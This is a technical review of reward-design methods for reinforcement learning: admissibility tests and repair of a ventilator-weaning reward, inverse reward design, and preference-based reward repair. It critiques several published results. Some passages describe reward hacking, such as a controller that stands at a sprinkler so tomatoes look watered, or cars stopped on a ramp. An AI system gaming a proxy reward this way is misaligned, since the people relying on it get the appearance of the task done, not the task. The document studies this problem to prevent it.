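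Prasad and colleagues avoid this on the map by adding a constant of 14 to the reward at each step before applying the tests. The constant makes all the values positive, but it also changes the ratios. In the example, (1, 0) fails because past practice scores 4 and the best policy scores 10. If the designer adds 10 points to every policy's total, the scores become 14 and 20, the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the reward passes, even though the gap between the policies is still 6 points. A large enough constant would make any reward pass.

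The thresholds therefore mean little unless the designer also states the constant. This matters for the ventilator, where the reward consists of penalties. Fixing the constant before seeing any results would at least stop a designer from tuning it until a favoured reward passes.

### Approximate solvers and noisy estimates

Real problems are too large for an exact solver, so the policy in step 1 is usually somewhat worse than the best policy. Huang and colleagues worked out how this affects their original test. Suppose the solver's policy is at most $\eta$ worse than the best. If it beats the expert by more than $\epsilon$, the best policy does too, so the test never rejects a consistent reward. It may accept an inconsistent one, but only if the expert is at most $\epsilon + \eta$ worse than the best policy.

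The rewards that such a procedure accepts may no longer form a convex set. For example, two neighbouring rewards might pass because the solver does slightly badly on them, while the reward halfway between them fails because the solver does well on it. Huang and colleagues call the procedure a weird separation oracle, a term from *Reducing Revenue to Welfare Maximization* (2013), a paper on mechanism design (the design of auctions and similar rules).

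The same reasoning applies to the ratio. If the solver always finds a policy worth at least 90% of the best, a threshold of 1.8 may accept rewards that would need a threshold of 1.8 / 0.9 = 2.0 with a perfect solver. A designer who knows roughly how good the solver is can compensate by lowering $\Delta_c$.

Prasad and colleagues say that their procedure still accepts every point in the set when the solver is approximate. This holds for step 3 but not for step 4, which can reject weights once the solver can fail. If training on (0.5, 0.5) produced a policy worth only 1.5, past practice would be worth twice as much, and step 4 would reject consistent weights. The rejection is useful because it stops a bad policy, but the designer should fix the training rather than the reward.

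Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that estimating $\mu$ introduces further error, which can change the result in either direction. In the example, C's first feature is estimated at 10. If the lower limit of that estimate is 5 and the true value is close to it, past practice earns about 80% of the best value under (1, 0), so that reward should have passed the consistency test. Step 3 would instead have rejected it and returned a cut based on the inflated estimate. Because the procedure checks consistency first, it can use an estimate before its precision is known. Running step 5 first would reveal the imprecise estimate, and the designer could then treat the result as missing evidence about the policy rather than a fault in the reward.

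### Separating the clinicians

Past practice is an average over many clinicians, who may work quite differently. Prasad and colleagues note that this variation can make the evaluable set larger than the consistent one, because varied records can be used to evaluate policies that the average clinician doesn't follow. They suggest modelling the differences between clinicians so that a controller can learn from the best ones and not only from the average.

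Huang and colleagues had already allowed for several experts, each with a separate limit $\epsilon_i$, so that a reward must satisfy every expert's inequalities. Suppose the example's past practice comes from two groups of equal size, one with feature expectations (6, 1) and the other with (2, 3). Their average is (4, 2), as before. With the same threshold of 1.8, testing against the average allows $w_1$ from 0 to 0.56, while testing against each group separately allows only 0.17 to 0.46. The weights (0.5, 0.5) fail the separate test because the second group earns only half of the best value under them.

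Kim and colleagues prove that adding another expert to such a test never enlarges the set of rewards that pass. The set must shrink if the new expert takes actions or reaches states that the others did not, and if the stated limit on how far that expert falls short of optimal is small enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had shown a similar narrowing when one of the experts is optimal. Kim and colleagues' result does not require an optimal or nearly optimal expert, provided the experts differ in ways that rule out wrong rewards.

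The test depends on setting each limit correctly. If a hospital overestimates its weaker clinicians and sets their limit too low, the test will exclude the true reward, and adding more clinicians cannot restore it.

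## Moving a rejected reward to the nearest admissible one

A designer whose reward fails either test still needs a reward to train on. Prasad and colleagues propose keeping the designer's weights, $w_{\text{init}}$, as a target and looking for the closest weights that pass both tests:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert w - w_{\text{init}}\rVert_2 \quad\text{over all admissible } w$$

The distance is Euclidean. The method assumes that designers know roughly what they want but not the exact weights, so the smallest change that makes the reward admissible should keep most of what they intended.

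### A repair that leaves the policy unchanged

In the three-policy example, the consistency test rejected the reward (1, 0) and returned a cut that limits $w_1$ to 0.5625 for non-negative weights that sum to 1. The repair therefore moves (1, 0) to about (0.56, 0.44). These weights also pass the evaluability test if C's lower limits are (7, 0), the more favourable of the two cases considered earlier.

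The best policy under the new weights is still C, so a controller trained on the repaired reward would behave exactly as before. C scores 5.6, compared with 4.1 for B and 3.1 for past practice. Raising the second weight gave past practice more credit for the second feature, which brought the scores close enough to pass. C stops being the best policy only when $w_1$ falls below 0.375. A designer should therefore retrain the controller after a repair and compare its behaviour with the old controller's.

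### Following the perturbed leader

Prasad and colleagues search for the nearest weights by adapting follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that Huang and colleagues used for a two-player game. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses the weights under which that policy does worst, limited to rewards consistent with the expert. In each round, both players make the choice that would have done best against everything the other has played so far. The algorithm adds random noise to the running totals behind these choices so that neither player is too predictable. Over many rounds, the average of the policies approaches the policy with the best worst-case performance.

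Prasad and colleagues keep the player who chooses policies and replace the opponent with a search for the nearest weights. Each round has three steps:

1. Add up the weights from earlier rounds, add random noise, and train the best policy for the total.
2. Estimate that policy's feature expectations, add noise again, and work out the inequalities for the two tests.
3. Among the weights that satisfy these inequalities, take those closest to the designer's original weights.

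After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the weights and a policy that picks one of the $T$ trained policies at random. In the 2019 preprint, Prasad and colleagues report that a round takes about 42 seconds, whether the reward has 3 features or 100. They filled the extra features with random noise, so this result is only about speed.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\xi$, the worst-case value of the average policy falls short of the best possible by at most

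$$\frac{k^2\,\big(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $k$ is the number of features. For three features, twenty rounds and 90% confidence, this comes to 26. Their proof scales the features so that no policy can be worth more than 3, so the limit is useless at twenty rounds. Bringing it down to 0.3 would take about 150,000 rounds, or 73 days at 42 seconds each. In any case, the proof covers the game between two players. Prasad and colleagues removed one of the players, and they offer no such guarantee for the version that remains.

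The printed algorithm also adds a lot of noise. Each component of the noise can be as large as $k\sqrt{T}$, which is 13.4 for three features and twenty rounds, while the absolute values of the designer's weights sum to 1. Huang and colleagues add the noise once to the running total, so it matters less as the total grows. Prasad and colleagues print it inside the sum, which adds it again for every earlier round and would make it much larger than the weights. They describe the noise as small, so their code may differ from the printed version.

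### Where the search can go wrong

A version of the search without noise shows how it can miss the nearest admissible reward. Suppose C's lower limits are (5, 0) and B's are (0, 3), the less favourable case from before:

- The search starts at (1, 0), and the consistency test moves it to (0.56, 0.44), as above.
- C is still the best policy, but now it fails the evaluability test. The cut is $w\cdot[0.6\,(10,0) - (5,0)] = w_1 \le 0$.
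- The only weights left are (0, 1), so the search stops there.

The repaired reward gives no weight to the one feature the designer cared about. Yet (0.29, 0.71) is also admissible and much closer to the original. The search missed it because the last cut is based on what is wrong with policy C, but the best policy at (0.29, 0.71) is B.

Averaging can also turn admissible weights into inadmissible ones. With lower limits of (7, 0) for C, both (0.25, 0.75) and (0.45, 0.55) are admissible, but their average, (0.35, 0.65), falls in the gap between the two admissible stretches. Prasad and colleagues do not report running the two tests on their averaged weights. The tests would be easy to add, since the designer has to train a policy on the final weights anyway.

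When there are few features, sweeping over a grid of weights avoids both problems. Prasad and colleagues tried this on two standard control tasks and an HIV simulator. In all three, the admissible weights formed distinct clusters, and a designer could pick the one closest to the original proposal.

### Repairing a reward for HIV treatment

The simulator models how a patient with HIV responds to treatment. The task comes from earlier research that, as Prasad and colleagues explain in their 2017 ventilator study, looked for the best way to cycle patients on and off drugs. At each step, the controller gives one of two drugs, both or neither. The true reward is

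$$R = -0.1\,V + 10^3 E - 2\cdot 10^4\,(0.7\,d_1)^2 - 2\cdot 10^3\,(0.3\,d_2)^2$$

where $V$ is the amount of virus, $E$ is the count of white blood cells that target it, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ equal 1 when the patient receives that drug. A step on drug 1 costs 9,800 points, as much as 9.8 units of $E$, while a step on drug 2 costs 180.

Prasad and colleagues trained an expert policy on this reward and recorded trajectories in which the expert sometimes chose a worse action at random. They then imagined a designer who knows which features are good and which are bad, but not how much each matters. This designer gives virus, cells and drugs weights of equal size, (−⅓, ⅓, −⅓). With thresholds of $\Delta_c = 2.0$ and $\Delta_e = 0.8$, twenty rounds changed the weights to (−0.11, 0.57, −0.32). A more extreme starting reward, which counted only cells, changed from (0, 1, 0) to (−0.14, 0.83, −0.04).

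The paper gives the true weights as (−0.1, 0.5, 0.4), with a positive weight on drugs. This conflicts with the formula, which penalises them, unless the drug feature itself is negative. But then the designer's negative weight would reward giving drugs, and Prasad and colleagues describe the repaired weight of −0.04 as a penalty. The likeliest explanation is a missing minus sign. It makes a large difference to the result:

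| Starting weights | Distance from true weights, if the drug weight is −0.4 | Distance if it is +0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.29, falling to 0.11 | 0.79, falling to 0.72 |
| Cell count only | 0.65, falling to 0.49 | 0.65, falling to 0.55 |

With the minus sign, the repair of the equal weights looks successful. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect the policy, so the ratios between them are a better guide than distances. The ratio of virus to cells fell from 1 to 0.19, close to the true value of 0.2. The ratio of drugs to cells fell from 1 to 0.56, slightly overshooting the true value of 0.8. The repair of the cell-count reward was much less successful. It introduced a penalty on drugs, but relative to the cell count this penalty was only about one-seventeenth of the true one.

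The preprint raises doubts about even this result. In it, Prasad and colleagues set the thresholds so that exactly three rewards from the sweep were admissible, including (0, 1, 0), and they state the same threshold values for the repair experiment. If (0, 1, 0) was already admissible, it was its own nearest admissible reward, and a correct search would have left it unchanged. Noise or approximation error may therefore have produced the change. The published version gives different thresholds but the same repaired weights to two decimal places, and doesn't explain why they match.

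The published sweep also shows that the tests may do little to narrow the choice of reward. With strict thresholds ($\Delta_c = 1.2$ and $\Delta_e = 0.28$), three rewards remained, with drug weights of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. If the missing minus sign is indeed a misprint, two of them would reward the controller for giving drugs, and a designer would have to reject those two on medical grounds.

Prasad and colleagues report only the weights, although they had a simulator and the true reward. They could have run the policies from before and after the repair to see whether the true reward rose.

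### Repairing the ventilator reward

The ventilator study has no true reward to aim for. It uses 6,883 admissions, all of patients whom the hospital successfully discharged after ventilation. Prasad and colleagues trained policies on 3,000 of these admissions and kept the other 3,883 for testing. The reward combines the three penalties examined earlier, for long ventilation, reintubation and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. The thresholds were $\Delta_c = 1.8$ and $\Delta_e = 0.4$.

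A designer worried only about long ventilation would start from (1, 0, 0). The repair moved this to (0.72, 0.14, 0.14), adding the two missing penalties. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the repaired reward leads to a controller that avoids removing the tube too early, without simply rewarding long ventilation.

The weights do not support this. For the patient in the earlier audit, who has been on the ventilator for 72 hours, the corrected penalty for long ventilation adds 9.1 × 0.72 = 6.6 if the controller waits another day. The penalty for removing the tube and having to put it back after 20 hours is 8.8 × 0.14 = 1.2, plus at most another 1.2 if every vital sign is abnormal throughout. The repaired reward would therefore still favour taking the tube out of a patient who is certain to need it back. The audit found that the reintubation weight had to be at least 7 times the ventilation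 weight to match an accepted risk of 15%, and here the ratio is about a fifth. The code may have used different features from the printed ones, but Prasad and colleagues show no decisions from the trained controller that would let readers check.

They tried three other starting points and measured the effective sample size of the best policy before and after each repair. They used stretches of about 20 hours from the test admissions:

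| Starting weights (long ventilation, reintubation, vital signs) | Repaired weights | Effective sample size before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | 8 | 14 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 | 304 | 352 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 | 32 | 37 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | 16 | 33 |

The effective sample size rose in all four cases, as the evaluability test is meant to ensure. But in three of them it stayed below 1% of the 3,883 test episodes, at 14 (0.4%), 33 and 37. With an effective sample size of 14, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about half a standard deviation of the outcome, which is too wide to detect most improvements in care. Only the reward that started with reintubation alone reached a usable level, 9% of the test episodes, and it was already at 8% before the repair. Whole hospital stays are often longer than 20 hours, and longer trajectories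 usually give more uneven weights, so the effective sample size for whole stays would probably be lower.

Two of the repaired rewards contain a negative weight on a penalty, which turns it into a bonus. The reward that started with vital signs alone ended with a weight of −0.21 on reintubation, so it gives the controller 0.21 points for each hour off the ventilator before a failed extubation. The penalty for vital signs can cancel this bonus only when at least six of the 18 monitored quantities are abnormal. Clinicians would reject such a reward, although it counts as an improvement under the repair method.

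This fault is easy to prevent. Huang and colleagues allow a designer to state known facts about the weights as linear inequalities, and the search in step 3 can include them. Requiring all the weights to be non-negative would rule out both bonuses. Also requiring the reintubation weight to be at least seven times the ventilation weight would build in the risk the clinicians accepted. If no admissible weights meet these requirements, either the records conflict with the clinical judgement or a feature needs changing.

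### Two versions of the same experiment

The preprint describes the same admissions, the same split between training and test data, the same discount factor and the same 20-hour stretches. Its numbers are very different:

| Starting weights | Repaired weights, 2019 | Effective sample size, 2019 | Effective sample size, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 2.0 to 13.3 | 8 to 14 |
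| 0, 1, 0 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 | 24.6 to 32.7 | 304 to 352 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 | 113.1 to 119.1 | 32 to 37 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 | 79.9 to 95.6 | 16 to 33 |

The preprint's threshold let a new policy score up to ten times as much as past practice, while the published version's threshold allows 1.8 times. This change could explain why the repaired weights differ. It can't explain why the effective sample size for reintubation alone, before any repair, was 24.6 in one version and 304 in the other, because the thresholds don't affect the starting rewards. The reward that was easiest to evaluate also changed, from the one based on vital signs in 2019 to the one based on reintubation in 2020.

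All eight comparisons show an improvement, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but the effect is small compared with the unexplained variation between the versions. Random choices in training can change both the policies and the estimates of the clinicians' behaviour, even when the records are the same. Neither version reports repeated runs, which would show how much of the difference came from chance.

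The two versions also differ on which rewards are admissible. In the preprint, they cluster at large weights on the penalty for abnormal vital signs. In the published version, they cluster at large negative weights on the penalty for long ventilation, which would favour keeping patients on the ventilator for longer. Prasad and colleagues interpret both clusters as a sign that clinicians are cautious about weaning. The caution may be real, since they say that clinicians tend to underestimate patients' readiness, but two such different clusters can't both describe it reliably.

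### When past practice is at fault

If clinicians wean patients too late, a test that compares new policies with theirs will favour rewards that penalise late weaning too little. If a designer's reward encourages earlier weaning, the repair then moves it back towards the habit the controller was supposed to correct. Besides a looser threshold, the main answer from Prasad and colleagues is to improve the policy in small steps. In their preprint, a hospital repeatedly uses a slightly better policy, evaluates it, and adds the new records to the old ones, so the range of behaviour in the records gradually widens.

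In the small example, with past practice at (4, 2), the consistency test allows $w_1$ up to 0.56. If the hospital adopts policy B, past practice becomes (5, 3) and the limit rises to 0.84, so the next reward can be closer to the designer's original (1, 0). But the limit rises in the same way whether the original was right or left out something important, so each round needs a check on patient outcomes that doesn't depend on the reward. The cycle also requires the hospital to treat patients with each new policy, and neither version of the study reports that this was done.

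Learning from the best clinicians, as Prasad and colleagues also suggest, could help if some of them already wean patients earlier and the records show that those patients do well. But it would not correct a habit that all clinicians share.

Two of the three researchers later worked on a problem where past practice was plainly biased, and they did not require the reward to stay consistent with it. *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* (Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues, 2022) examines how clinicians give potassium, magnesium and phosphate to intensive-care patients, using data from 13,234 hospital visits. Clinicians had placed 73% of potassium orders and 88% of magnesium orders when the patient's level was already normal or high.

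The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the reward that would best explain these decisions. For potassium, the estimated weights on the costs of treatment were slightly negative, as if clinicians preferred to give the drug even when it did nothing for the patient's potassium level. The researchers instead trained their controller with positive weights on cost, and it recommended 61.7% fewer potassium replacements than clinicians had given. The two sets of weights are 0.19 apart, less than the 0.34 by which the repair moved the duration-only ventilator reward. A small distance between weights therefore need not mean a small change in treatment, although the comparison is rough because the features differ and clinicians do not perfectly maximise any reward.

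The researchers could justify this departure because the blood tests showed overtreatment independently of the reward. They tested the policy only against past records, so whether it would benefit patients is unknown. When a designer has similar evidence of a bad habit in past practice, I think the consistency test is more useful for finding where the new reward conflicts with that practice than for restricting the reward.

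### Thresholds, missing features and outcomes

The designer chooses both thresholds by hand, and the repaired reward can depend heavily on them. In the small example with C's lower limits at (7, 0), changing $\Delta_c$ has this effect on the repair of (1, 0):

| $\Delta_c$ | Repaired weights |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43, 0.57 |
| 1.8 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| 2.0 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 1, 0 (no repair needed) |

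Prasad and colleagues advise setting the thresholds by trust in the records and by how much uncertainty is acceptable, which is sensible but doesn't produce a number. A designer can at least repeat the repair over a range of thresholds and see whether the resulting policies differ. Zhao argues that researchers should treat sensitivity to the reward as a main analysis, and that if small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, they have found a problem with the specification.

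Reweighting also cannot add a feature that the designer left out. The search may instead shift weight to correlated features or find no admissible reward. A large change in the weights is therefore a reason to look for a missing feature before accepting the repair. Adding candidate features barely lengthens each round of the search, but it soon makes a grid sweep over the weights impractical.

The ventilator study's most serious gap is that it does not estimate how patients would fare under any repaired reward. Effective sample size measures how well the records cover a policy, and a policy that copied the clinicians exactly would get the highest possible score. The data also include only patients who were successfully discharged, so they cannot show whether earlier weaning leads to more deaths. Prasad and colleagues describe reward design as one part of a longer process that also includes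 defining the patient's state and identifying confounders (factors that influence both the treatment and the outcome).

### Little later use

Little published work seems to apply or extend the repair method. The electrolyte study does not mention it. *medR* (2026) automates reward design for sepsis, ventilation and kidney support, and compares its rewards with hand-written ones and with ones written directly by a language model, but not with repaired ones. *medR* also reports that, on its own patients, an existing reward based on ventilator-free days gave too little feedback, and it warns that a fixed reward may not transfer between groups of patients even within one dataset. A designer would have the same reason to repeat an admissibility test for each new group.

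The lack of follow-up may be due more to how researchers treat reward design than to the method itself. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck for reinforcement learning in clinical care and argue that the field should benchmark it and publish it as research in its own right. Some newer methods learn the reward from judgements about which of two trajectories is better, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does for sepsis. These comparisons can show that a recorded treatment was poor, which the admissible-set method cannot learn from the clinicians' decisions alone.

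## Repairing a reward with human judgements

Clinicians can recognise a bad outcome even when their records contain many similar ones, and designers know more about their goals than they write down. Three methods use this knowledge to correct a reward. Inverse reward design needs only the written reward and the setting its designer had in mind. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) also needs people to compare pairs of trajectories a controller has produced. Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS) has people compare imagined trajectories, so no controller has to try anything unsafe.

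### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. Her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she had not considered. The weight her reward puts on lava is not evidence of what she wants, because changing that weight would not have affected the robot's behaviour in her tests.

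The method assumes that designers tend to pick rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights and $\mu(\tilde w)$ the feature expectations of the policy they produce in that setting. If the true weights are $w^*$, the chance that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde w)\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta\, w^*\cdot\mu(w')\big)}$$

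The sum runs over every reward the designer might have written, and $\beta$ is higher for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*)\,P(w^*)$$

The first ventilator example shows what this does. Suppose the designer writes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), could have written any of the five sets of weights in that example, and considers all five equally likely to be right beforehand:

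| Candidate for the true weights | Policy it favours | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | Cautious | 25% | 39% |
| 1, 0, 0 | Eager | 3% | 0% |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Eager | 21% | 8% |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | Never wean | 26% | 16% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 (as written) | Cautious | 25% | 37% |

If the designer is reliable, the reward that counts only ventilated hours is practically ruled out, because the cautious policy does badly under it. But the weights the designer wrote are slightly less probable than (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). This can happen because the written reward counts as evidence only through the policy it produces, and both sets of weights favour the cautious policy.

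The lava weight works the same way. If the original setting contains no lava, every policy has a lava total of zero there, so the lava weight drops out of every term in the formula. Seeing the reward therefore doesn't change the weight's probability distribution.

Each term in the sum requires training a policy, so an exact calculation is rarely possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of alternative rewards or apply inverse reinforcement learning to the proxy's policy, as though an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method takes as known the proxy, the range of rewards the designer chose from, and the algorithm that turns a reward into a policy. In practice, someone has to guess the range of rewards.

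### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A controller that maximises the average reward over all the candidates behaves as though the average weights were certain, so the uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead plan for the worst case, as Huang and colleagues later did, using a sample of weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ from the distribution:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau\, \min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)$$

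Here $\phi(\tau)$ holds the feature totals of trajectory $\tau$. Suppose each step costs 1 point, a direct route takes four steps including one on lava, and a detour takes eight steps, none on lava. If the sampled lava weights are −10, 0 and 10, the direct route is worth −14, −4 or 6, and the detour is always worth −8. The direct route is better on average, but a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Planning for the worst case would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

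Worst-case planning also depends on the zero point chosen for the features. If the designer measures every feature as a difference from some action, that action always scores 0, and the planner chooses another action only if it scores higher under every sampled set of weights. The zero point therefore determines what the controller does when the sampled weights disagree about which action is best. In the lava tests, the best zero point was the average of the features in the original setting, which steers the robot towards familiar behaviour. Taking the worst weights separately at each step also worked better than taking them once for the whole trajectory. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same options in a later version of the method.

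A ventilator controller cannot avoid a patient the way a robot can drive around lava. If a patient has an illness that the designer never considered, and the illness adds the same unknown amount to the value of every action, it does not change which action has the best worst case. The uncertainty could still trigger an alarm to call a clinician.

### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps made of cells. The original maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new ones were 5% lava. In one version, the robot could detect lava directly, but its reward gave lava an arbitrary weight. In another, two sensors gave matching readings on all the familiar terrain, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target.

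The harder versions had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings per cell. In one, the researchers fitted a proxy to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, so the value it assigned to lava was arbitrary. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target.

The robot that used inverse reward design touched lava in far fewer runs than one that optimised the proxy directly. The improvement was most reliable in the simple versions and with raw readings. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target. The researchers generated all the proxies themselves, so the experiment does not test whether real designers make the kind of errors the formula assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the method's error model is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes.

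Inverse reward design also makes a more basic assumption, that the reward works in the setting the designer wrote it for. The highway merge breaks this assumption, because the reward for average speed fails there when the controller is strong. The method would then treat the cars stopped on the ramp as evidence that the designer wanted them there. A designer who had approved the reward after watching a small network merge normally could avoid this by using that network's feature expectations in the formula. Without a record of approved behaviour like this, the method cannot repair a reward that was wrong from the start.

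### A model of how people choose

People who cannot write the right reward may still be able to say which of two trajectories is better. To learn from their answers, a method needs a model of how answers relate to the true reward. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If $G(\tau)$ is the total true reward of a trajectory, a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))}}$$

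Under the logistic choice model, a judge comparing two behaviours with equal reward has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-reward behaviour is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 99.3% when they differ by 5. Multiplying the whole reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but turns a difference of 0.5 into 5, which raises this chance from 62% to 99.3%. The scale of the reward therefore determines how reliable people are assumed to be.

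Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses this model to learn a whole reward from comparisons, which can take a great many of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed PBRR to keep the proxy and learn only a correction $g$, a neural network that adds or subtracts reward at each transition:

$$R(s,a,s') = R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
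2. Run this policy and a reference policy $k$ times each.
3. Ask a person to compare every trajectory from the first policy with every trajectory from the second, which makes $k^2$ pairs.
4. Fit $g$ again from scratch to all the comparisons so far.

### Lowering rewards rather than raising them

Many corrections would fit the same comparisons. To choose among them, PBRR divides the pairs into $D^+$, where the original proxy agrees with the person, and $D^-$, where it disagrees. It then minimises a loss with three terms:

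$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

The first term is small when the corrected reward makes the person's answers likely. The second penalizes any correction to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. The third applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It penalizes raising the better trajectory's reward, so reversing the ranking by lowering the worse trajectory's reward incurs a smaller penalty.

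A small example shows why the direction matters. Suppose four behaviours are possible:

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C (reference policy) | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 6 |

Training on the proxy produces A, and a person who compares A with C prefers C. If the correction lowers A's reward to 3, the next policy chooses B, the best of the four. If the correction instead raises C's reward to 11, the next policy copies the reference policy. The following round compares C with itself, so nobody learns anything about B.

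This works because the proxy overrates the behaviour that training finds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking are of this kind. But suppose D had a true reward of 12. After the first correction, training would produce B, the person would prefer B to C, and the proxy would rank them the same way. The correction would then stop, and no controller would ever try D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give examples of both kinds.

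Another weakness is that the penalties apply to the total correction over a trajectory, so adding 5 points at one step and removing 5 at another incurs almost no penalty. A later controller might learn to reach the first step and avoid the second. This is not reported in the experiments, but a designer could check for it by plotting the correction at each step.

### Why the comparison needs a reference policy

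An earlier method, residual reward modelling, also adds a learned correction to a proxy. It compares pairs of trajectories from the current policy, choosing the pairs whose ranking is most uncertain. Cao and colleagues used it successfully on robot arms, with proxies that already led to some progress on the task.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show how the correction fails with a worse proxy. In a small grid world, the controller should water all the tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes only look watered. The first policy goes straight to the sprinkler and waters a few tomatoes on the way. Its trajectories are all similar, and people prefer those that water more tomatoes along that route. The correction therefore raises the reward on the route, and later policies keep returning to it and leave the rest of the garden dry.

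Comparing the proxy's trajectories with those of a reference policy exposes features that all the proxy's trajectories share. The reference policy need not perform well, since it only has to behave differently. In one test, replacing it with an untrained network made little difference. This is convenient in a simulator, but it would not be acceptable to collect trajectories by running an untrained network on patients.

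PBRR's performance depends on the proxy reward it starts from. In the grid world, it did not reach near-optimal performance when the researchers started from a random reward. Learning a reward from scratch can also fail. After 1,800 comparisons, one reward learned this way gave credit for visiting tomatoes, and the resulting policy stood beside a tomato that it had already watered.

### Results in four simulated tasks

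Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the grid world and on the highway, pandemic and insulin simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. In the insulin task, the true reward is health risk and the proxy is the cost of treatment. They ran each of the main experiments three times, with a different random seed each time.

| Task | Length of one episode | Comparisons per round | PBRR after two rounds |
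|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 100 steps | 361 | Ahead of all alternatives |
| Highway merge | 300 steps | 361 | Level with learning from scratch |
| Insulin dosing | 5,760 steps (20 days) | 1,521 | Ahead of all alternatives |
| COVID restrictions | 192 steps (192 days) | 6,241 | Ahead of all alternatives |

The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, residual reward modelling, and keeping the proxy but penalising departures from the reference policy, as in *Correlated Proxies*. PBRR's final policies matched or beat all of them, and beat the reference policy in every task. Six additional runs confirmed most of these results. Across all nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round in three tasks, and no alternative significantly beat it in any task once the comparisons had begun. In the highway task, PBRR's advantage was not significant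 against every alternative.

Without its two extra penalties, PBRR was less stable and scored lower in all four tasks. In the grid world, it also learned to overvalue whatever the reference policy did. Removing only the penalty on pairs that the proxy ranked correctly hurt performance the most in the COVID task. In the insulin task, the penalty on raising the better trajectory mattered more.

The researchers also tried proxies that were meant not to be optimistic, and PBRR still did best. They call a proxy optimistic if it never scores a transition below the true reward. Their "pessimistic" COVID proxy is optimistic by this definition, because it reduces the penalty for critical cases to one-twentieth and so raises the score of every transition with critical cases. The insulin proxy and the altered grid-world proxy are therefore better tests. PBRR also repaired the altered grid-world proxy,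 though it needed more comparisons.

### What the simulated judge could see

The researchers generated every answer in these experiments from the true reward and the Bradley–Terry model instead of asking people. They explain that asking experts for so many comparisons would have been too expensive. At one minute per pair, a single round would take 6 hours for the highway, 25 hours for insulin and 104 hours for COVID.

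A designer could ask the expert for fewer comparisons, because the 6,241 pairs in a COVID round involve only 158 trajectories. The expert could rank these with about 1,000 well-chosen comparisons, and the ranking would determine the answer for every pair. This assumes that the expert's answers are consistent with each other.

The simulated judge also discounted the future by a factor of 0.99 per step. In the insulin task, the researchers split each 20-day episode into three parts of almost a week for the judge to compare. With a step every five minutes, the first day of each part carried about 94% of the weight, so a dangerous night later in the week would hardly have changed the judgement. A clinician would presumably notice that night, so the insulin result may not hold for human judges.

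Noise is another difference. In the grid world, the researchers made the judge less reliable by halving the reward gap in every pair. The judge was then right only 75% of the time on pairs it had previously answered correctly 90% of the time, and PBRR's performance fell. A smaller increase in noise had no effect. The researchers did not run this test on the three larger tasks.

### The theorems and the tested version

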